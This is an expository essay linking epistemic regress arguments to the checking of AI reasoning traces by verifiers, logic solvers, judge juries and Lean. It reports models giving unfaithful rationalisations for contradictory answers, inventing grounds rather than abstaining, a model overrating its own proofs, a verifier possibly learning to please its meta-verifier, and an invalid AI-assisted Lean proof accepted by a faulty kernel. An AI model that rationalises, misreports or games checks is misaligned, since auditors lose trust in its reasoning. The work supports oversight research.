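Each link entails the one above it. For example, if R is true and R implies link 1, then link 1 is true. Let P be "the truck may cross" and let Q be "the truck weighs 36 tonnes". The first link on the left is then "the truck weighs 36 tonnes, and if it weighs 36 tonnes it may cross". The first link on the right is "the truck weighs 36 tonnes, and if it weighs 36 tonnes it may not cross". The two chains can't both be true, yet both are endless and neither repeats a link. If that were enough to justify a claim, the driver would be justified in believing both that she may cross and that she may not.

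Infinitists need a reason other than circularity to reject either chain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they forbid any reason equivalent to a conjunction that includes the claim it supports. In standard logic, Q & (Q → P) is true in exactly the same cases as Q & P, so the three links on the left reduce to Q & P, then R & Q & P, then S & R & Q & P, and each contains the claim it is supposed to support. But any statement that entails P is equivalent to itself and P together, so infinitists who applied the rule literally would have to reject every deductive argument, including the clock series.

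Klein again relies on availability. Being able to write a chain down doesn't make its reasons available, because a person must also have a credible way of coming to believe them. He argues that, paradoxes aside, nobody will have both chains available. This looks right for the bridge, where a driver who can see a sign reading 40 has a credible way to believe that a 36-tonne truck may cross, but no such way to believe the opposite.

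Andrew Cling objected in 2004 that whatever infinitists add to rule out one of the chains might be all that a theory with finite chains needs. If the driver's eyesight is what favours the left-hand chain, a foundationalist will ask what the rest of the chain is for. Klein could answer that eyesight determines only which reasons she has, and that giving them still adds justification. This is consistent, but he would be conceding that being endless and non-repeating doesn't distinguish a good chain from a bad one. His idea that justification emerges from a whole series doesn't help either, since it would emerge from the right-hand series in the same way.

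Aikin (2008), in *Meta-epistemology and the varieties of epistemic infinitism*, divides infinitists by how much they demand and by whether they are "pure", and argues that the impure versions are easier to defend. Impure infinitists require endless reasons but let something else contribute justification too. For the driver, this could be her experience of seeing the sign, which supports one chain and not the other. This seems a better reply than Klein's, because Aikin openly concedes what Klein's "credible way" leaves implicit. But impure infinitists must then explain why an experience can support a belief but can't end the chain of reasons. Their view is also hard to tell apart from that of Fran, the open-minded foundationalist.

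### Models that argue for incompatible answers

A language model that has never seen the bridge can write the beginning of either chain. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested whether models do something similar when nobody has tried to mislead them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that compare two things, such as the release dates of two films. The second question in each pair reverses the order of the two things, so one answer is yes and the other is no. They asked 15 models each question ten times and requested step-by-step reasoning.

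Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one pair of questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model correctly said no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often wrongly said no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It said no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it.

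The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to questions of that type leaned towards yes or no, and the errors went the same way as the lean. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 7.42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 6.54%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with DeepSeek R1 at 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a small thinking budget, at 0.04% (two pairs).

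All of these models are now old, and the lowest rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous, which could account for a few failures but not for a rate of 13%. A model might also recall different facts when the wording changes, without rationalising anything. This could explain many of the cases in which a model gave a film two different release dates, but not those in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The latter made up a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs across models with at least 30 such pairs.

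*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the reasoning of eight models that were given factual questions along with a document containing a wrong answer. In one set-up, a user introduced the document after the model's first answer. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model followed the document in one set-up and rejected it in the other. The reasoning in these opposite pairs had a textual similarity score of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with matching answers and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a document that called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Both times, it recalled that he was an astronomer who co-discovered a comet and also taught guitar, but it rejected the document's claim only once. The other time, it allowed that there might be another Seki in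 politics.

This is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it may seem. The two set-ups gave the models different instructions, so some changes of answer were reasonable. Two careful people could also write down the same facts and disagree about what follows, and a general similarity score can easily miss the one sentence where their reasoning differs. The samples were also small, with at most 13 opposite pairs for any model. GPT-4o's reasoning did change reliably with its answer. The study does suggest that a list of true and relevant facts in a trace may be of very little help to an auditor in predicting the model's answer.

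When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The model failed to reach a yes or no at least once in ten tries on 27.1% of the questions with the small budget, but on only 6.5% with the large one. The researchers read some of the responses and found that the model had at first declined to answer for lack of information, but had invented grounds for a yes or no when given more room to reason.

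A model's ability to give another reason shows that it can produce relevant text. It doesn't show that the claim has more support than before, or that the model's answer depended on the new reason, which takes a different kind of test to establish. The new text is sometimes useful because it names something the auditor can check, such as an inspection report. An auditor with time for one more question may learn more by opening a new conversation and asking whether the truck must stay off the bridge. If the model produces an equally fluent argument for that, its reasons for crossing gave the answer little support. If it gives the same answer as before, it may still be repeating the same mistake about the rating. If its response leaves open whether the sign reads 30 or 40, the haulier should check the sign.

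## How are the steps of a trace checked?

The haulier can check one bridge by going to look at the sign, but someone auditing thousands of traces needs a program to do most of the checking. Researchers have built several kinds of checking program, which differ in how they decide whether a step is good. Each accepts some claims without further support, and how far an auditor can trust a pass depends largely on which claims those are.

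### Scoring each step with a trained verifier

One widely used checker is a process reward model, a language model trained to score the steps of a solution. It takes the question, the earlier steps and the step to be scored, and returns a number between 0 and 1. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and counts the solution as free of errors if no step scores below 0.5.

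The verifier learns to judge steps from labelled examples. In some training sets, people marked the steps right or wrong. This is slow, so other developers have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. This seems right about labels that come from counting completions, since a model that guessed the bridge was rated for 40 tonnes would get full marks if the guess happened to be true.

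Labels can also come from another model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a verifier without human labels by distilling the judgement of an ordinary language model. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low score for a verifier trained on "pseudo-labels" and concludes that annotations of individual steps remain particularly important for finding the exact step that went wrong.

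Verifiers are usually tested on ProcessBench, a set of solutions to maths problems in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A verifier must identify that step or report that there is no error. Its score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and b is its accuracy on solutions without one. A verifier that accepts every solution has a = 0, so it scores 0.

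Scores fall sharply on harder mathematics. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps from solutions that leading models of 2025 wrote for recent competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained verifier, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 69.7 when simply asked to find the error. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) that trained verifiers go out of date quickly because general models keep improving, and Qwen's verifiers took 860,000 training examples to make.

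*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (November 2026) reported a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked 200 ProcessBench solutions. The model located 85 of 100 errors exactly and passed 97 of 100 error-free solutions. The solutions came from the two easier parts of ProcessBench, where OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini had already located 88.9% and 83.5% of the errors. Opus 5.5 came within one step of the marked error 94% of the time, so some of its misses may be disagreements about where a mistake begins.

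Most trained verifiers are given only the steps up to the one they are scoring. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, found that such a verifier put the first error in the right place in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6%, and missed it in the rest. When the verifier was also given the later steps, the misplaced share fell to 15.7%. They think this is largely because a verifier without the later steps mistakes a useful detour for an error.

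*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem, a bad step that looks fine until a later step relies on it. Suppose the model writes "call the truck's weight W, 12 tonnes" and later "W is less than 40, so the truck may cross". The first line is true of the empty truck. A verifier reading forwards may accept it and reject the later line, although the mistake was leaving the load out of W. Wang and colleagues therefore test each step both as a conclusion from what precedes it and as a premise for what follows, and look more closely where the two results disagree. An auditor who only asks "why?" would test each step as a conclusion but not as a premise.

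### Judging each step on its own premises

A long trace gives a judge a lot of irrelevant text to read. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) first ask a language model to identify a step's premises, which are the earlier steps it depends on. Together the premises must be enough to verify the step, and each must be necessary. For "36 is less than 40, so the truck is under the limit", the premises are the total and the rating. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against the premises alone.

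Finally, a program follows the links to find "accumulation errors", which are steps that are sound in themselves but depend on a faulty premise. If the bridge is really rated for 30 tonnes, "the truck is under the limit" is an accumulation error. This check applies Dancy's point that an inference shows only that if its premises are justified, its conclusion is too.

On incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o identified 13% of accumulation errors when it read the whole trace and 45% with the premise links. Across correct and incorrect grade-school solutions, its average accuracy at classifying steps rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. With the links, the smallest models also rejected good steps much more often. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on correct solutions fell from 91.9% to 65.4%, though larger models usually lost far less.

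The accuracies in this experiment measure agreement with labels from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its annotated samples and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5.

Splitting a proof into pieces doesn't help a checker much by itself. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a sentence-by-sentence checker repeatedly passed invalid proofs, as did two checkers that read each proof as a whole.

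When every step is linked to its premises, the chains end in the text of the problem. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which uses GPT-5 to find premises, counts the question as step 0 and lets later steps cite it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) allows a step to have no links if it only takes a fact from the supplied documents. Counting the question as a step helps an auditor distinguish figures the user supplied from figures the model guessed. If the haulier's message gives the truck's weight as 12 tonnes, that figure has a link to the message, whereas a guess of 40 tonnes has none. The audit does not check whether the message itself is correct.

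The links also show which errors matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that about 89% of the errors in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME, a mathematics competition, were not used to derive the final answer, whichever of two models drew the links. Many of these errors were on paths that the model had abandoned, so an auditor who follows the links back from the answer can ignore them. *LCoT-GV* (2026) describes a related method, Graph-of-Verification, which starts at the root of the graph and stops checking a branch as soon as it finds an error there.

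### Translating the steps into logic

The methods above all rely on a language model to judge whether a step follows. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) makes that check with Z3, a program that works out whether one logical formula follows from others. A language model translates each step into a formula, and Z3 tests whether it contradicts or follows from the formulas already established. If it does neither, the language model looks for a premise that would make the step follow, which can come from the question, a supplied document or common sense.

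Suppose the haulier's message gives the truck's weights but doesn't mention the bridge's rating. The check would then go roughly like this:

1. "The empty truck weighs 12 tonnes and the load 24." The language model finds both figures in the message and adds them as premises, and Z3 confirms that the step follows.
2. "The total is 36." This doesn't follow yet, because nothing connects the total to the two weights. The language model adds a common-sense premise, that a loaded truck weighs as much as the truck and its load together.
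3. "The bridge is rated for 40 tonnes." The message doesn't support this. If the language model finds no premise for it, the program reports the step as ungrounded. But the model might offer "bridges on lorry routes are rated for 40 tonnes" as common sense, and Z3 would then pass the step.
4. "36 is less than 40." Z3 can establish this by arithmetic.
5. "The truck may cross." The language model adds the missing rule, that any vehicle lighter than a bridge's rating may cross it, and the conclusion follows.

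The most useful result is the rule in step 5, which the trace never stated. An auditor who reads it may think of the second truck on the span or the limit on each axle. Z3's check won't reveal either one, because it tests only whether formulas are consistent and whether one follows from others.

Z3 alone is a very weak check. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the premise for the first step is identical to the step. That is harmless when the question really contains the statement. But any step that contradicts nothing before it will pass Z3 if a copy of it is supplied as a premise, so the method depends on a language model to confirm that each premise comes from the source it cites or is acceptable as common sense. Feng and colleagues make this confirmation optional. They acknowledge that the translation can also be wrong, and that their method can't guarantee that the original trace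 or its premises are correct.

The same example shows why a solver is useful. Charlie was born in 2005, and the trace gives his age in 2023 as at most 18. Feng and colleagues write that if the trace had given "at most 15" instead, their program would report a contradiction with the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. But being at most 15 is compatible with being at most 18, so Z3 would show only that the step doesn't follow.

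They tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter (puzzles built from small sets of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (questions about tax law):

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Traces that passed when the program could add no premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Correct answers among traces that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
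| Correct answers among all traces | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

Hardly any traces passed on what they stated alone, so almost every pass depended on premises that the language model added. On ProofWriter, where the question contains the facts and rules, a pass was good evidence that the answer was correct. On BioASQ, a pass raised the chance of a correct answer by only three percentage points, and about 60% of all traces reached a correct answer but failed the check.

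Feng and colleagues also sent the errors back to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. On BioASQ the pass rate rose from 25.3% to 33.4%, but accuracy rose only from 81.4% to 82.0%. On ProofWriter the pass rate rose by 15 points and accuracy fell slightly. An auditor who does the same should expect the pass rate to improve more than accuracy.

If the model writes in a formal language from the start, no translation is needed. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models for proofs in a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checked every line. Models often made inferences in these proofs that they rejected when shown them in isolation, which supports judging a step apart from its surroundings. But the problems are purely abstract, so there is never a figure like 40 whose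 source needs checking.

### Asking for support until confidence stops rising

An older system comes closest to the philosophers' regress. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, start with a possible answer and ask a language model for premises that would entail it. They then ask for premises for those premises, and so on. Every claim gets a direct score, which is the model's confidence when asked whether the claim is true. A claim with premises also gets a proof score:

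proof score = (product of the premises' overall scores) × (confidence that they entail the claim)

The overall score is the higher of the two scores. The program keeps a set of premises only if it raises the claim's score. Otherwise, the program discards the premises and generates no further support for that claim. It also stops at a fixed depth.

Suppose the model gives "the truck may cross" a direct score of 0.80. It gives 0.98 to the total of 36 tonnes, 0.95 to the rating of 40, and 0.97 to the inference from them. The proof score is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.90, which is higher than 0.80, so the program keeps these premises. The program then searches for premises that support the rating and finds "the sign reads 40" at 0.96 and "road signs are accurate" at 0.97, with 0.99 for the inference. Their product is about 0.92, which is lower than the rating's own score of 0.95, so the program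 discards the two new premises and accepts the rating without further support.

The rule therefore ends the questioning wherever the model is more confident in a claim than in any argument for it. This is sensible for "2 + 2 = 4", but in the bridge example it drops the one reason the haulier could have checked. A reason can't lower a claim's score, which fits Klein's view that giving reasons helps. But it raises the score only if the model is more confident in the premises than in the claim, a condition that Klein's infinitism doesn't have.

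A model's confidence in a premise also doesn't guarantee that the premise is true. Tafjord and colleagues found that their system would generate some proof even for a false claim, such as a proof that a rabbit has six legs because rabbits are animals and animals have six legs. They use the model's own scores to reject such premises, so a false premise that the model scores highly will pass the check. The system answered questions about as accurately with proofs as without them. People who read the proofs judged that over 70% clearly showed how the answer followed from a set of facts.

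### Checking every step against the problem itself

An auditor can rarely compare a trace with a complete record of what each step should have used. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) could do so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* because they used iGSM, a program that generates word problems and keeps a graph of which quantities depend on which.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 glands and 18 ilea. That is 39 organs per manatee, or 16 modulo 23, so the answer is 21 × 16, or 14 modulo 23.

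A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

- It defines every name before using it.
- Each step uses exactly the quantities that the graph prescribes.
- The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
- The last quantity it defines is the one in the question.

If a trace adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea when it should have added the number of glands, it gets the right total because both numbers are 21, but it still fails the second check.

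Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the main model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty, including problems longer than any in training:

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces among these that passed the syntax and arithmetic checks |
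|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers came with an invalid trace. The program couldn't parse 352 of these traces, and another 14 misused names in ways visible from the trace alone. The other 384, about 16% of all correct answers, had errors that the program found only by comparing the trace with the problem. Nearly all of these used a wrong quantity. There were no arithmetic errors, so an auditor who redid the sums would have found nothing wrong. When the model was trained for twice as long, about 29% of correct answers still had invalid traces.

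The unusual arithmetic probably makes these harmless errors more common than they would be elsewhere. Of the 377 traces with a wrong quantity, 234 were unaffected because it had the same value as the right one, which happens fairly often when there are only 23 possible values. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Even this check doesn't test whether a step should have added or multiplied. At 23 operations, 109 traces passed all four checks but still came with a wrong answer.

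Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. For "swapped" training, they paired each problem with a trace from an unrelated one. For "shuffled" training, they took the first 10% or more of a trace's sentences and put the tokens in random order, leaving the rest intact. None of these models ever produced a valid trace, yet some of them answered well:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
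|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model with swapped traces scored 81.7%, lower than the model that wrote no trace. Most of the problems in that column are short enough for a model to solve without writing anything down. On longer problems, both models fell close to the roughly 15% that a model could get by always answering 0. The swapped traces did not help the model reach its answers, which it found in some other way.

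The shuffled traces helped the model, even though the checker rejects them entirely. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model got 74.9% of the 15-operation problems right, compared with 24.7% for the model that wrote no trace. This may be partly because the shuffled block still contains the right names and numbers and is followed by readable steps.

A model can also learn from its training traces to leave out unnecessary steps. The main model almost never computed a quantity it didn't need, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps.

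They say that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and they did not measure whether the traces were faithful. They also say that extrapolating directly from such small models to frontier systems would be unwarranted.

The methods stop asking for support at different points:

| Method | How it judges a step | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | Compares the step's score with a threshold, such as 0.5 | Human labels, or labels made by another model |
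| Premise links (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Asks a model whether the step holds given its premises | The text of the problem |
| Translation into logic (Feng and colleagues) | Tests whether the step's formula follows from earlier formulas and added premises | The question, supplied documents and common knowledge |
| Recursive support (Tafjord and colleagues) | Compares direct confidence in a claim with the score of its best proof | Claims whose score no proof can raise, or a depth limit |
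| Exact checking (Puduppully and colleagues) | Compares the step with the problem's graph of dependencies | The definitions in the generated problem |

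## Who checks the checker?

Every method of checking a trace ends in a verdict, such as "this step follows". The verdict is also a claim, so the haulier can ask why anyone should accept it, which starts a second regress, this time about the checker. The haulier might doubt the rule the checker used, or accept the rule but doubt that the checker applied it properly.

### Rules that nobody argues for

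Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed what happens when someone demands an argument for every rule. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a short piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) If two lengths both match a third, they match each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both match a third length.
- (Z) Those two sides match each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks it to grant this as a further premise, C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, then points out that it still needs a reason to go from A, B and C to Z. So Achilles adds D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has recorded about a thousand steps and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

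Each new premise leaves the same gap between the premises and the conclusion. At some point a reasoner has to go from premises to a conclusion without adding the rule as another premise. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1903 that we can consider "if p, then q" without asserting p or q, whereas someone who reasons "p, therefore q" asserts both. Achilles keeps adding statements of the first kind, but he needs the Tortoise to make an inference.

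An auditor can still reasonably ask for a missing rule when that rule could be false. In the bridge example, "any vehicle lighter than the rating may cross" was worth making explicit because it is a claim about bridges and can be false. If the auditor then asks for "if any vehicle lighter than 40 tonnes may cross, and this truck weighs 36, then this truck may cross", the addition contains nothing further that anyone could look up or find to be false. A logic program such as Z3 avoids the Tortoise's regress because it applies its rules instead of listing them all as premises. Evidence can help answer the separate question of whether the program applies them correctly.

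### A verifier for the verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to write mathematical proofs and another to check them. The checking model, or verifier, lists the faults it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward in training depended on how close it came to their scores:

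score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

A verifier can earn this reward in full even when its reasons are wrong. If a proof goes wrong at its fourth step, a verifier that scores it 0 because of a nonexistent mistake in the second step still gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts also grade some of the verifier's reports, and used those grades to train a "meta-verifier" that judges whether the faults in a report exist and justify the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, the average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier awarded those grades, so part of the rise may show only that the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier grades highly, not more accurate ones.

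No third model checks the meta-verifier. The verifier and meta-verifier both learned from experts' labels, and the series of checks originally ended with those labels. The meta-verifier confirms reported faults, which Shao and colleagues point out is easier than finding them. If the verifier reports that step 4 divides by zero, the meta-verifier has to examine only that objection. But it can't catch errors that the verifier overlooks, so the system depends on running the verifier many times to find them.

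Repetition also let the developers replace most of the experts' work. To label a new proof, they ran the verifier several times and had the meta-verifier vote on each report that found a fault. If the vote upheld enough of the lowest-scoring reports, the proof got that lowest score. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof got a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The developers still checked the quality of the automatic labels against experts' judgements and found that the two agreed well.

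The benefit of running a verifier repeatedly depends on why it misses an error. If each run independently has a 10% chance of detecting the error, the chance that 64 runs all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the verifier can't recognise that type of error, all 64 runs will miss it.

On the hardest problems, the system used 64 checks per proof and kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 or it had done 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the best proofs. They accepted complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave the system 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. These results are better evidence for the verifier than the rise to 0.96, because the grades came from people and not from a model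 that had helped to train it.

The experiment also suggests that asking a model to check itself is a poor substitute for a separate check. When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They improved its self-assessments by basing 24% of its reward on their accuracy.

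### A jury that had the answer

Judge models can do much worse outside competition mathematics. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1, to assess other models' analyses of possibly insecure code. Each juror saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, then judged whether the code had a vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. A program took the majority vote on each point and combined the results into a label of correct, partially correct or incorrect.

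For DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury's labels matched the human labels in 42% of 59 cases. A rule that called every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The jury also fell below this baseline on the analyses by the two other models. Adding up the results for all three gives the following counts:

| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partially correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (34) | 4 | 27 | 3 |
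| Partially correct (35) | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| Correct (102) | 18 | 26 | 58 |

The jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. It also rejected many correct ones. According to the human labels, 18 of the 25 analyses it called incorrect were correct, so an auditor who discarded everything the jury rejected would have discarded mostly correct analyses. When Li and colleagues told the jurors to quote code in support of each condition for a vulnerability, the jury called almost nothing correct.

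More information does little to help a judge that can't tell whether an argument is sound. The jury had the reference answer but still passed three incorrect analyses as correct, including one that falsely claimed that null characters cause a memory overflow.

These figures probably understate how well the jury would do on ordinary cases, because Li and colleagues deliberately included a large share of cases that their monitor had got wrong. A jury of models from three companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did better on the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct. It judged 71% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses correctly, against a baseline of 53%, although Gemini returned usable votes in only 15 of the 59 cases. On the three-way labels, this jury didn't beat the baseline for either of the two models tested.

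The human labels are open to question too. One member of the research team supplied them, and a second expert labelled DeepSeek-14B's analyses using the same material as the jury. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.56, and the jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. So the human labels were an imperfect standard, but the jury did poorly whichever person was right.

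Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better judges. They add that once a judge may be better than the human reviewers, its agreement with them no longer shows that it is right. An auditor then needs other evidence, such as the result of running the reported attack. In the null-character case, the auditor could give the program text with a null character in the middle and check whether any memory overflows.

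### Does a tool's approval add support?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that passing a claim through a tool gives it no extra warrant. They describe an AI agent that consults a "risk expert" tool, which is really a second language model. The agent's software records the reply as a tool result, just as it would record a sensor reading. The agent then treats the second model's opinion as something it has observed.

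Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a claim's warrant consists of the observations behind it and the rules that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a rule that someone has validated. Querying a database can do this, while sorting existing data only preserves what the observations already show. A language model produces more propositions, which they say the system should never count as observations.

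It is good practice for an audit log to record where each confirmation came from. If the log of a bridge audit reads "rating confirmed: 40 tonnes", the haulier needs to know how the tool confirmed it. The confirmation is new evidence if the tool looked up the bridge in the road authority's database, but only another guess if it queried another model that had not examined the bridge.

Romanchuk and Bondar also conclude, more strongly, that a language model judging another's work is circular and that no improvement in the models can fix this. They limit this conclusion to systems that don't distinguish between kinds of tools, but the argument doesn't work even there. It relies on the claim and the verdict both being model-generated propositions, but propositions of the same kind need not depend on each other. A second witness can support the first even though both give testimony. Her support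 becomes circular if she believes her account only because she heard his, as a judge model's might if it defers to the answer it is judging.

A judge's track record can also supply the missing observations. If experts have found that a verifier was right about 95 of 100 similar proofs, its approval of the next proof is some evidence that the proof is correct, even though the verifier has made no new observation. Given the record of Li and colleagues' jury, its verdict of "incorrect" deserves little weight. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the judge has been right about similar cases, and who decided that it was right.

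### What a proof checker takes on trust

Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, reduces the number of judgements an auditor has to trust. A person or an AI system can find a proof by any method. Lean then turns the proof into a fully explicit derivation, which a relatively small program called the kernel checks. The tools used to find the proof may contain bugs, but the kernel should reject any invalid derivation they produce.

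As Carroll's dialogue would lead us to expect, the kernel has rules that it carries out as well as axioms, which are statements that a proof may use without proving them. Lean's three standard axioms are, roughly:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from anything known not to be empty.
- Related objects become equal when a construction groups them together.

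The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, each of which rules out more ways for a proof to mislead:

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this statement, given everything the file imports |
| List of axioms | No earlier theorem has a missing proof, and nobody has added an axiom |
| Replay of the stored proof | No program slipped in a theorem that the kernel hadn't checked |
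| Comparator | The theorem matches a statement that the user wrote separately, and the submitted code couldn't interfere with the check |

The second check matters because an author can write "sorry" as a placeholder for a proof. A theorem that depends on the unfinished one still gets its check marks, but the missing proof appears in the list of axioms. An author could also add an axiom such as "every bridge on a lorry route is rated for 40 tonnes" and derive the safety of the crossing from it. The researcher Jason Rute said in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

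The manual recommends the comparator for high-risk cases, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs that may be deliberately misleading. After this check, a user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, the comparator and the protected environment in which it builds the proof. The user must also have written down the right statement.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work this arrangement can save. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, and in August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a proof in Lean that closely follows his. The agents took 11 days, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the project's platform. The platform kept a shared graph of theorem statements, and agents worked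 on different parts in parallel. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

The finished proof uses only the three standard axioms, and the comparator confirmed that its conclusion matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem. The proof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. An auditor doesn't have to read the 13 million lines to know whether the theorem is true. A misleading name for an intermediate theorem would do no harm, because later proofs can use only what that theorem formally states. The auditor does have to understand the final statement, which involves little more than whole numbers, addition and powers.

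### Faults in the kernel

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

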